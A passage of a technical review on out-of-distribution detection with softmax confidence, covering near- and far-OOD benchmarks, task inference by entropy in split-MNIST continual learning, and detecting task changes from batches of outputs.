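Letters are harder to reject than photographs because they share strokes with digits. In Sikar and colleagues' test, one lower-case z produced an output only 0.009 from the average output for the digit 2.

An unrelated image usually differs from the training images in many ways, such as its colours, textures and background, any of which can weaken the network's response. A new class from the same source differs only in what defines the class, so it is more likely to share features with the training classes, as with the cats and dogs that Li and colleagues describe.

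Benchmarks describe these cases as near-OOD and far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of detection tests, defines near-OOD images as ones that differ only in their classes, while far-OOD images also come from a visibly different domain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the tests to larger datasets and gave these AUROCs for the largest softmax probability:

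| Trained on | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |

Using the ImageNet rows as evidence that similar classes are harder to detect is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues grouped those test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. ImageNet has so many varied classes that they couldn't easily decide which images were "near" by content. They did group the CIFAR test sets by content. There, near images were harder to detect by less than three points for CIFAR-10 and were easier to detect for CIFAR-100, so images that look unrelated to a person aren't always easier to detect.

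Results for text are similarly uneven. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on some topics from a collection and used the remaining topics as unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 75% for newsgroup posts but 92% and 95% for two sets of news stories. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and only 61% on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style than tweets are.

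A more recent benchmark is better evidence because it removes most of the differences in source. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's own test photographs and found 655 mislabelled images whose real subject isn't among the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that was originally labelled an electric ray.

With the best of 21 detection scores on each benchmark, EVA02-L, a strong pretrained network, had an FPR95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a carefully checked set of objects outside ImageNet's classes) and 65.0% on the new benchmark. The new benchmark has 655 images, so sampling error is less than four points either way and can't explain a difference this large. The selection of images may explain part of it. Every image had already fooled whoever labelled it, so the 65% applies to unusually confusing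 new objects rather than typical ones.

Good calibration can also conflict with good detection. A calibrated classifier should have low confidence on a blurred dog if it often gets blurred dogs wrong, but a detector that uses low confidence to find new classes would then wrongly reject the dog. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of their ImageNet tests in which blurred, redrawn and resampled images of known classes count as familiar. They found this version significantly harder for every current method.

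### Do better classifiers detect new classes better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful. In *Open-Set Recognition*, they found that networks that classify their training classes more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting images from new classes. If so, ordinary progress in classification should gradually solve the detection problem.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this for networks of the same design. They trained classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes in seven ways, mainly varying how they altered the training images. The least accurate classifier (83.4%) had the lowest near-OOD AUROC from plain confidence (81.0%), and the most accurate one (87.3%) had the highest (84.1%). The other five ranked in almost the same order on both measures.

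On the newest benchmark, accuracy also correlates with the best AUROC on the new images, at about 0.9 across the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. But this correlation depends heavily on one old, weak network and a few strong ones. Four networks with accuracies between 89.1% and 89.3% had AUROCs ranging from 77.5% to 81.4%.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to detection across different tasks, because detection depends mainly on which unfamiliar images the network receives. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network was 98.3% accurate and detected typeface letters with an AUROC of 85%. Their CIFAR-100 network was only 79.3% accurate but detected photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 91%.

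Other changes can improve detection without improving accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training a CIFAR-10 network with additional unfamiliar images raised its near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8%, while its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6%.

More accurate networks for the same task tend to detect unfamiliar images better, but the gains are modest. Between the least and most accurate of Rozumnyi and colleagues' eight networks, classification error fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while the lowest FPR95 fell only from 80.2% to 65.0%. Better classification can improve detection even less for pairs of digits, because a network that separates 0s from 1s is already almost perfectly accurate.

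### Plain confidence in 2026

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives recent figures for the largest softmax probability, using Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | Group | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet categories) | Near | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| NINCO | Near | 81.7% | 61.2% |
| Textures | Far | 83.3% | 60.9% |
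| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 85.8% | 49.3% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 89.9% | 37.3% |

With softmax confidence alone, the newer model averages an AUROC of 76.8% on the two near-OOD sets, whose classes resemble the training classes. This is less than one point above the older, less accurate ResNet-50's average in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Newer scores can do better than plain confidence, but not dependably. ASH, which alters a network's features before computing a score, raised ResNet-50's far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7%. On Swin-T, its average AUROC over all five sets was 45.4%, worse than guessing, compared with 82.5% for plain confidence. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a method that cut the average FPR95 on this network from 57.9% to 39.2%, so plain confidence is far from the best available choice there. Plain confidence remains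 a sensible baseline because it needs no tuning and rarely fails as badly as ASH did here.

The problem remains in much larger networks when the new classes are similar enough to the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that score an image against written class names and apply a softmax to the scores. For SigLIP2-g, which has 1.9 billion parameters, the entropy of that softmax had an FPR95 of 71.8%.

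They then added the names of the benchmark's 522 unfamiliar subjects to the list, without changing the network, and the FPR95 fell to 6.0%. A real detector wouldn't have those names, but the result shows that this network's features distinguished most of the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones. Its softmax confidence missed them because the probabilities compared only the 1,000 familiar classes.

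## Choosing the right task from confidence alone in split-MNIST

If unfamiliarity lowers confidence, the most confident classifier in a network trained on all five split-MNIST tasks should indicate which task an image belongs to. For an image of a 4, the 4/5 classifier should be more confident than the other four.

*Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a rule for task inference. After the network has learned all five tasks, an unlabelled image passes through each task's classifier, and the classifier with the lowest entropy supplies the answer:

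$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t} H\bigl(p^{(t)}(x)\bigr)$$

where $p^{(t)}(x)$ is the softmax output of task $t$'s classifier for image $x$. *HyperMask* (2023), a later method for learning tasks in sequence, uses the same rule.

Suppose an image of a 4 produces these outputs, which are invented for illustration:

| Classifier | Answer | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 | 97% | 0.135 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 62% | 0.664 |
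| 4/5 | 4 | 99.9% | 0.008 |
| 6/7 | 6 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 8/9 | 9 | 99.99% | 0.001 |

The 8/9 classifier has the lowest entropy, so the final answer is "9", even though the 4/5 classifier gives the correct digit a probability close to 1. The rule works only if all four wrong classifiers have higher entropy than the right one.

Comparing the classifiers' confidence has an advantage over setting a threshold. Messy handwriting may lower the confidence of all five, but the right one can still be the most confident.

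The test also requires that later training leave the early classifiers intact. To ensure this, von Oswald and colleagues used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It turns each task's embedding, a short list of numbers, into a complete classifier for that task. During training on a new task, a penalty discourages changes to the weights that the hypernetwork produces from the old embeddings. With the task given, accuracy on split-MNIST averaged 99.79%, both right after training on each task and at the end of the sequence. When the task was chosen using entropy, accuracy was 69.48%.

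### Where the lost accuracy goes

*Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera et al., 2021) repeated the test with many variations, averaging ten runs of each. The conventional version, with two hidden layers of 400 units and one fixed set of weights per task, scored 99.65% when the task was given and 70.88% when it was inferred from entropy.

Nearly all of the difference comes from choosing the wrong task. A classifier for the wrong pair has no output for the correct digit, so every wrong choice produces an error. The right classifier misclassifies only 0.35% of images, so it accounts for at most 0.35 percentage points of the 29.12% error. The entropy rule must have sent 28.8% to 29.1% of the images to the wrong classifier.

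A random choice among five tasks would be right 20% of the time, so entropy carries information about the task. But entropy is far from reliable for a single image.

We can check this account against an easier version of the test, in which the network only has to say whether a digit is the first or second of its pair. Here a classifier for the wrong task can still give the right answer by chance. If it did so half the time, von Oswald and colleagues' accuracy would rise from 69.48% to about 85%, close to the 87.01% they measured.

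Henning and colleagues ruled out forgetting as the cause of poor task inference in this architecture by training five separate networks, which had no shared weights to overwrite. These scored 99.77% with the task given and 70.39% with the task inferred, no better than the single hypernetwork that stored all five classifiers.

There is also little reason to blame careless training for the poor result. Henning and colleagues searched over settings such as the learning rate and chose those that gave the entropy rule the highest accuracy. This favours the rule, and a real application could do it only with labelled images from every task. Their result was still only 1.4 points higher than the one from 2019.

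The rule picks the right classifier only if that classifier is more confident than all four others. If it had a 92% chance of being more confident than each of them, and these chances were independent, the rule would pick it about 72% of the time. So the rule can fail for more than a quarter of images even when classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar digits.

### Other networks

Henning and colleagues also tried a smaller network and LeNet, a small convolutional network. The table includes results for choosing the task by the largest probability instead of by entropy.

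| Classifiers | Task given | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units, one hypernetwork | 99.72% | 63.41% | 48.41% |
| Two layers of 400 units, one hypernetwork | 99.65% | 70.88% | 56.56% |
| Two layers of 400 units, five separate networks | 99.77% | 70.39% | 63.69% |
| LeNet, one hypernetwork | 99.87% | 72.33% | 57.22% |
| LeNet, five separate networks | 99.92% | 85.50% | 70.98% |

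Accuracy is nearly constant when the task is given but varies by 22 points when it is inferred, so two networks that tell 4s from 5s equally well can respond very differently to a 9. Henning and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may suit the problem because their design favours local structure in images. This fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that adding convolutional layers improved detection after accuracy had levelled off.

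For LeNet, sharing a hypernetwork made task inference worse. Part of the 13-point difference might come from generating the weights indirectly, but five LeNets that each had their own hypernetwork still scored 82.85%, so most of the loss seems to come from sharing one hypernetwork among the tasks. The shared classifiers still separated their own digits almost perfectly, so the loss can't be forgetting in the usual sense. The penalty keeps the old weights only roughly fixed, and perhaps the small changes affect a classifier's confidence on other tasks' digits without affecting how well it separates its own.

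Even the separate LeNets sent about one image in seven to the wrong classifier.

### Bayesian weights, stored images and batches

For the Bayesian versions, Henning and colleagues drew 100 plausible sets of weights for each task and applied the entropy rule to their average prediction. In networks with two layers of 400 units, accuracy was 71.73% when each weight had its own bell curve of plausible values, and 71.91% when a second network generated the weights, which lets them vary together. The standard errors are 0.6 to 0.9 points, so neither result is clearly better than the conventional 70.88%. A radial posterior, which spreads out the weights in another way, lowered accuracy to 66.01%.

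The benefit depended on the network. Bell curves raised the smaller network's accuracy from 63.41% to 70.07%, but five separate Bayesian LeNets scored 85.52%, practically the same as the 85.50% that conventional LeNets scored. With a shared hypernetwork, the more flexible method raised LeNet's accuracy from 72.33% to 77.56%.

With many sets of weights, we can also choose the task on which they agree most. This gave 71.73% and 71.43% for the two methods that scored 71.73% and 71.91% by entropy. Choosing by the disagreement term in the entropy, which Mukhoti and colleagues also use, gave only 46.53% and 53.68%.

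Methods that use more information did much better. These results are for networks with two layers of 400 units:

| Method | Accuracy, task not given |
|---|---|
| Store 100 images per task and mix them into later training | 88.85% |
| Store 100 images per task and use them to make the other Bayesian classifiers unsure | 90.83% |
| Generate imitation images of earlier tasks and mix them into later training | 91.79% |
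| Same, with a hypernetwork protecting the image generator | 95.30% |
| Train a separate task classifier on imitation images | 89.59% |
| Choose one task for 100 images at once, with Bayesian classifiers | 99.72% |

The method in the second row addresses the gap in the training loss most directly. At the end of the sequence, Henning and colleagues briefly retrained each classifier on the stored images. They gave images from other tasks either evenly split labels or labels that changed at random, so the classifier could lower its loss on them only by being unsure. This raised accuracy from 71.73% to 90.83% with just 500 stored images in total. But each classifier had now trained on the other tasks' digits, so the result doesn't show that it would be unsure about an unfamiliar image, such as a shoe.

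The batch result depends on knowing that all 100 images come from the same task, which lets a modest advantage on each image add up. Henning and colleagues write that every method benefits equally from batches, but they give figures only for the Bayesian methods.

### Easier and harder tasks

Henning and colleagues ran the same comparison on several other problems. The Bayesian column shows the results for bell-curve weights, with the task again inferred from entropy.

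| Problem | Tasks | Conventional, task given | Conventional, task inferred | Bayesian, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 3 | 99.78% | 44.90% | 81.07% |
| Permuted-MNIST, layers of 100 units | 10 | 95.05% | 75.84% | 89.90% |
| Permuted-MNIST, layers of 1,000 units | 10 | 96.73% | 94.15% | 96.14% |
| Permuted-MNIST, layers of 1,000 units | 100 | 95.90% | 70.08% | 85.84% |
| CIFAR-10 in pairs of classes | 5 | 93.77% | 54.83% | 61.90% |
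| CIFAR-100 in groups of ten | 10 | 85.16% | 40.35% | 42.36% |

In the point-classification problem, six tight clusters lie evenly spaced around a circle, and each task is to separate two of them. The conventional network scored 44.90%, which is poor because a random choice of task would be right a third of the time and the clusters don't come close to overlapping. Maps of the network's entropy showed rather arbitrary confidence outside each task's own clusters. Henning and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which constrains the output only where there are training data. The more flexible Bayesian method scored 100%.

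Individual networks drawn from one of the Bayesian methods also tended to be overconfident away from the training points, but in different places, and only their average was suitably uncertain.

On permuted-MNIST, the larger conventional network lost less than three points when it had to infer the task, as Farquhar and Gal's objection to this benchmark would predict. But the smaller network lost 19 points, so the rule can fail even on an easy change of task. Henning and colleagues note that size wasn't the only difference between the networks, since the larger one received images with extra blank pixels, which may have made the shuffles easier to tell apart.

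With 100 shuffles, a random choice of classifier would be right 1% of the time. An accuracy of 70.08% is impressive by comparison, but the user still loses 26 points. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a separate task classifier on imitation images, it identified the shuffle almost perfectly, and overall accuracy was 96.00%. The images evidently contained enough information to identify the shuffle, but the classifiers' confidence did not reliably indicate it.

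The CIFAR-10 tasks were harder than the pairs of digits. Five separate networks reached 58.67% accuracy, and a much larger network with 36.5 million weights reached 57.50%. The larger network reached 95.75% when it was given the task, so at least 38% of the images went to the wrong classifier when it was not. Storing images also helped less than with digits, raising the Bayesian result only from 61.90% to 64.76%. Henning and colleagues suspect that 100 images per task are too few to represent such varied photographs.

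### Two scores that should agree

Choosing the task by the largest probability instead of by entropy lowered accuracy from 70.88% to 56.56%. This is puzzling because both scores should rank two-class outputs identically. Henning and colleagues define both scores in the standard way and don't explain the difference in accuracy.

The likely explanation is the rounding that Pearce and colleagues call saturation, although this is an inference from the numbers. If the right classifier has a gap of 30 between its two logits and a wrong one has a gap of 20, both of their largest probabilities round to exactly 1. The program then has to break the tie, typically by choosing the task that comes first in the list.

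Entropy still distinguishes the classifiers because computers can store very small numbers more precisely than numbers very close to 1. The smaller probability is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the gap of 20 and $9 \times 10^{-14}$ for the gap of 30. Multiplying each by its negative logarithm gives entropies of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $3 \times 10^{-12}$, so the lower entropy still identifies the right classifier.

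The rest of the results mostly fit this explanation. The two scores gave the same accuracy for the Bayesian classifiers retrained to be unsure about other tasks (90.83%) and for the conventional network on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (54.83%), where such extreme gaps should be less common. The scores differed most for conventional and flexible Bayesian classifiers on easily separated digits. In a few cases the largest probability did slightly better than entropy, which lucky tie-breaking can cause.

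For at least 14% of the images, entropy chose the right task and the largest probability didn't. If rounding is the cause, a wrong classifier's confidence on each of these images must have rounded to the same value as the right classifier's. Such ties occur almost only at or extremely near 100%, so no practical threshold on the wrong classifier's confidence could detect that the digit was unfamiliar.

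### One softmax for all the digits

A network can avoid choosing among separate classifiers by using a single softmax over all the digits seen so far. It starts with outputs for 0 and 1 and adds two more for each new task. After the last task, it classifies each image directly as one of the ten digits.

Such a network fails for a different reason when it is trained one task at a time. When the training images contain only 8s and 9s, each image pushes the logits for 0 to 7 down, and no image pushes them up. By the end, the network classifies almost every image as an 8 or a 9. About a fifth of the test images are 8s or 9s, so its accuracy is about 20%.

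Measures against forgetting do not necessarily prevent this. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and synaptic intelligence works similarly. Van de Ven and Tolias reported accuracies of 19.96% and 19.99% for the two methods, as quoted by Henning and colleagues, whose own version of EWC reached 27.32%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, EWC scored 20.40%, and Henning and colleagues confirmed that it correctly classified only images from the last task.

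This 20% comes from the network predicting mostly the most recent classes, although guessing the task at random would give a similar figure. The network would still do this even if unfamiliar images reliably lowered its confidence.

Providing all ten outputs from the start raised EWC's accuracy only to 30.21%. Henning and colleagues suspect that training on the early tasks strongly lowers the outputs for future digits, and that the protection against forgetting makes this hard to undo. Giving each task a separate two-way softmax removes the competition between old and new digits during training. With this change, a Bayesian version of EWC scored 96.40% when the task was given and 47.67% when it was inferred from entropy.

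That is still 23 points below the result for separate weights. In the EWC network, all tasks share the hidden layers and differ only in their output weights. Henning and colleagues suggest that hidden layers trained on every task produce similar features for all the digits, so only the output weights can lower the confidence of a classifier for the wrong task.

### Task inference as outsider detection

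Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, explain why good classifiers aren't enough. If each image belongs to exactly one task, the probability that it shows class $j$ of task $k$ is a product:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k, x)\; P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is within-task prediction, the job of the 4/5 classifier when it receives a 4. The other factor is task prediction. If the 4/5 classifier gives "4" a probability of 99% and the network gives task 4/5 a probability of 70%, the result is 69.3%. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total cross-entropy loss is

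$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{within}} + L_{\text{task}}$$

In this example that is $0.010 + 0.357 = 0.367$. Even a perfect 4/5 classifier would remove less than 3% of the loss.

Kim and colleagues then connect task prediction to OOD detection. Suppose each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to that task. We can turn the detectors into a task predictor by dividing each estimate by the sum of all of them. If the right detector gives 95% and the four others give 5% each, the right task gets

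$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 4 \times 0.05} \approx 83\%$$

More tasks make the problem harder. With 100 tasks and equally good detectors, the right task would get only 16%.

In general, if the detector for task $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$ on an image from task $k_0$, the task-prediction loss is at most

$$e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_{k} \bigl(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\bigr)$$

which goes to zero as the detectors become perfect. The reverse also holds. We can use a task predictor's probability for each task as that task's detector, and the detector's loss will be no larger than the predictor's. Kim and colleagues conclude that accurate classification without task labels requires both good within-task prediction and good OOD detection, and that together they are sufficient. This applies even to a network with a single softmax and no explicit detectors, because we can compute the task probabilities by adding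 up its class probabilities.

In their split-MNIST experiments, they measured how well the outputs of each task's classifier separated its own two digits from the other eight, then averaged the AUROCs. HAT, SupSup and the hypernetwork all give each task its own protected part of a network or its own set of weights. HAT learns which hidden units each task may use, and SupSup selects a different subset of fixed random weights for each task. LwF, by contrast, has outputs that are biased towards later tasks. The third column is the AUROC raised to the fourth power, which is the chance that the correct task's classifier scores higher than the other four if each comparison is independent.

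| Method | AUROC | AUROC to the fourth power | Accuracy, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 85.8% | 54% | 56.6% |
| SupSup | 90.7% | 68% | 70.1% |
| HAT | 94.5% | 80% | 81.9% |
| LwF | 99.2% | 97% | 85.5% |

The simple calculation comes within three points for the first three methods. It is a rough guide, because AUROC compares one classifier's scores on different images, while task inference compares different classifiers' scores on one image. But it shows why an AUROC of 91%, which would be respectable on most detection benchmarks, leaves almost a third of the digits misclassified.

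LwF doesn't fit because good detection within each task doesn't help choose the right task if some tasks' outputs are systematically too high. AUROC doesn't measure this bias, since adding a constant to all of one classifier's scores doesn't change their order. The theorem accounts for it by using the detectors' cross-entropy loss, which depends on the actual probabilities.

Kim and colleagues mostly chose the class with the largest logit across all tasks. This rule is especially sensitive to such differences because ordinary training doesn't constrain the overall level of each classifier's logits. For the hypernetwork, they also tried choosing by softmax confidence at a temperature of 5, which raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.3%. With two classes, this is nearly the same as choosing by entropy, so the result roughly replicates von Oswald and colleagues' 69.48%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes,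 however, the hypernetwork scored lower with entropy (49.3%) than with the largest logit (53.4%).

Kim and colleagues tested whether better detection would improve accuracy. They replaced the ordinary training of HAT and SupSup with CSI, a method that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar images.

| Method and data | Task given, before and after | Task not given, before and after |
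|---|---|---|
| HAT, split-MNIST | 99.9% → 99.9% | 81.9% → 94.4% |
| SupSup, split-MNIST | 99.6% → 99.0% | 70.1% → 80.7% |
| HAT, pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | 96.7% → 98.7% | 62.7% → 87.8% |
| SupSup, pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | 96.6% → 98.7% | 62.4% → 86.0% |

Accuracy without the task given rose by 11 to 25 points, while accuracy with the task given changed by about two points at most. CSI also changes how the network learns features, and it averages predictions over rotated copies of each test image, so the improvement isn't due to a better confidence score alone. But the improvement shows that the original networks were losing accuracy because they couldn't recognise which images belonged to other tasks. Rescaling each task's outputs using a few stored images raised HAT's split-MNIST accuracy further, from 94.4% to 96.9%.

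The theory sets a requirement for the network but gives no method for meeting it. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that this kind of learning is possible if OOD detection is learnable, but Fang and colleagues showed that OOD detection is not learnable in general.

Task inference may still be easier than detecting arbitrary unfamiliar data, because the possible tasks are known. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary OOD detector doesn't use this knowledge. Their method compares how likely an image is under one task with how likely it is under the others, using stored images and what the network has learned about the other tasks. This comparison supplies some of the information about unfamiliar data that, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a model of the familiar data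 alone lacks.

The advantage disappears when an image belongs to none of the learned tasks. The lowest-entropy rule always picks one of the five, so it would assign an image of a shoe to a pair of digits. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to such images, for which the network needs a way to reject every task. The same problem arises during training whenever a new task begins, because no classifier for it exists yet. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the network didn't have to detect new tasks because the researchers marked the boundaries between tasks.

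## Noticing that a new task has begun

Suppose a network that has learned to tell 0s from 1s starts to receive 2s and 3s, and nobody marks the change. Whether a program can detect the change depends mainly on whether it receives a single image, a batch of images, or images with their labels.

### When only the labels change

A change in the meaning of the labels alone can't affect a fixed network's confidence, and no other detector can notice it from unlabelled images either. Suppose the images are still 0s and 1s, but the correct label for a 0 is now "1" and the other way round. A detector looks at $n$ unlabelled images and raises an alarm with probability $a(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The images come from the same distribution $p$ before and after the change, so

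$$P(\text{alarm after}) = \int a(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, p(x_1) \cdots p(x_n)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_n = P(\text{alarm before})$$

A detector that catches the swap 90% of the time must also raise a false alarm 90% of the time when nothing has changed. Its AUROC is 50%, however many images it examines. The argument doesn't depend on the softmax, so it also applies to Bayesian networks and to models that estimate how common each image is.

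The same change is obvious when labels are available. If the network normally gets 99.5% of digits right, the chance of two errors in a row is 1 in 40,000, but after the swap it gets nearly every digit wrong.

Swapped labels can affect the network's confidence indirectly, through training. If the network trains on them, its weights change and its confidence may dip for a while, so a program that monitors only confidence might detect the swap.

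In split-MNIST the images change too, so a detector without labels at least has a chance.

### One image at a time

In *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors* (2021), Mehta, Liang and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on the five pairs of digits in turn. After each task, they measured the entropy of its predictions on test images from all five pairs, averaging the outputs of 100 sampled versions of the network. When the network had learned only 0 and 1, entropy was higher on the four unseen pairs than on the 0s and 1s. Entropy then fell for each new pair as the network learned it and stayed low for the earlier pairs.

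This is the pattern a detector needs, and Mehta and colleagues say the higher uncertainty can identify data from unseen tasks, but they left a proper detection test for future work. They also didn't measure a conventional network's entropy, because they think non-Bayesian methods have no principled way to estimate uncertainty. We therefore can't tell from their plots how much of the difference came from averaging 100 versions.

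Tuor, Wang and Leung (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning Using Bayesian Approaches*, likewise argue that their theoretical properties make Bayesian networks better suited to continual learning than standard networks. They report better results than existing continual-learning methods, but those results don't show how a standard network's confidence changes when it is given the next pair of digits.

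Kim and colleagues' split-MNIST results are more useful for this purpose. The three methods that protected each task's weights had AUROCs of 85.8% to 94.5%. We can convert these into rough alarm rates if we assume that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

| AUROC | New digits flagged, 1 false alarm per 20 familiar digits | New digits flagged, 1 false alarm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 2% |
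| 85.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 94.5% | 73% | 20% |

At one false alarm per thousand digits, even the best of these classifiers would miss four out of five new digits.

Methods that prevent forgetting can make a new task harder to notice. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) notes that most of them restrict how far the weights can move, which lowers the network's confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar data and shrinks the difference in confidence between them. A network partway through a sequence of tasks may therefore detect unfamiliar data less reliably than one trained once on the same digits.

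### Averaging over a batch

A program that can wait for several images can average their scores. Keep the assumption of bell curves with equal spread, and let $d$ be the distance between the average familiar score and the average new score, in standard deviations. For a single image,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. An AUROC of 75% corresponds to $d = 0.954$, so the typical new image is only about one standard deviation from the typical familiar one.

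Averaging $n$ independent scores keeps the two means where they are but divides the spread by $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With 25 images, the number in brackets rises from 0.674 to 3.37, and the AUROC rises from 75% to 99.96%.

| AUROC for one image | 4 images | 25 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59.9% | 73.5% | 89.6% |
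| 75% | 91.1% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

The same arithmetic explains how Henning and colleagues reached 99.72% accuracy by choosing one task for 100 images at once. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, this method raised their Bayesian network's accuracy from 61.90% to 92.94%. It only requires the choice for a single image to be right more often than chance.

The calculation is optimistic if the images aren't independent. If one person wrote all 25 digits and the scores had a correlation of 0.1 as a result, the AUROC would be 96.6% instead of 99.96%. Mixing old and new digits in a batch is a bigger problem. If only 5 of the 25 digits are new, the average moves by a fifth as much, which cancels the benefit of averaging and returns the AUROC to about 75%.

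### Comparing whole distributions

Average confidence doesn't show which answers a network gives. A network trained on equal numbers of 0s and 1s might be almost 100% confident on every image, familiar or not, so its confidence couldn't reveal a new task. But if it classifies 80% of the new digits as "1", the balance of its answers has changed, and we can detect this by counting its answers over a batch.

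The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects such differences. For every value, it compares the share of familiar outputs below that value with the share of new outputs below it, and reports the largest gap. In this example, half of the familiar images have a probability for "1" below 50%, compared with 20% of the new images, so the gap is 0.30. With a large familiar sample and 25 new images, a gap of more than about 0.27 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would raise an alarm. It would also raise an alarm for a batch that happened to contain mostly real 1s.

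Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied this test to the softmax outputs of ordinary classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each of the ten outputs separately and divided the 5% significance level by ten to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. They then altered the test set, for example by adding noise to the images, rotating them, or removing some images of one class.

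The table shows how often the tests detected a change. The first three rows are averages over all the alterations, and the last three use the softmax outputs.

| | 10 images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Only class 0, some images distorted | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
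| Some images of class 0 removed | 0% | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Rabanser and colleagues found that softmax outputs were the best overall choice among the representations they compared, even though the classifiers had not been trained to detect change. The outputs also worked better than the predicted class alone, so the probabilities contained additional useful information. The researchers point out that existing classifiers can therefore be used as shift detectors without retraining.

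None of these alterations introduced a new class. The one closest to a change of task left only images of class 0, and 20 images were enough to detect it every time. A switch from 0s and 1s to 2s and 3s might be about as easy to detect, but only if the new digits change the distribution of the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs can change while the distribution of the outputs stays the same, although they think this is very unlikely unless someone arranges it deliberately. They also say that their method can't be used to tell whether a particular image is unfamiliar.

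The tests sometimes detected real differences that had little practical importance. They flagged MNIST's own training and test sets as different, apparently because the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They also detected a difference between photographs of objects taken from opposite ranges of angles, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. A program that started a new task after every alarm would have done so unnecessarily in these cases.

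### Entropy and loss during training

Henning and colleagues tested whether entropy reveals the start of a new task while a network is training. They used permuted-MNIST with ten tasks of 5,000 training steps each. At every step they recorded the loss and the entropy of the predictions on the current batch, and looked for peaks over windows of ten steps. Both signals stay high for a while after a new task begins, so they paused the detector for 1,000 steps after each alarm.

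A threshold detects every task change without false alarms if it is below the lowest peak at a real boundary and above the highest value anywhere else. Such thresholds existed for both entropy and the loss. They covered 65.80% of the signal's range for entropy and 14.11% for the loss, so a threshold chosen in advance seems more likely to work for entropy.

However, this comparison favours entropy. With ten classes, entropy can't exceed 2.30, but the loss has no upper limit. One very high loss peak would widen the range and shrink the percentage of workable thresholds, even though the peak is easy to detect. Permuted-MNIST also favours entropy because, as Henning and colleagues note, entropy works only if the inputs of successive tasks are sufficiently distinct. They didn't repeat the comparison on split-MNIST.

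*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) also reports detecting every task change, with no false alarms, across ten permuted-MNIST tasks. It applies Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, to scores from successive batches. Any threshold from about 0.9 to 1.8 gave this result, although the method skips the test for the first ten steps of each new task.

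### Why labels make overconfidence useful

On split-MNIST, the loss can reveal a change of task that entropy misses, because it can rise while the network stays just as confident. Suppose the network gives one of its two outputs 99% for every image. On familiar digits it is nearly always right, and its loss is about 0.01. When the task changes to 2 against 3, the labels are again "first" and "second", and the network may be right about half the time. The loss is 0.01 for each right answer and 4.6 for each wrong one, so the average rises to about 2.3.

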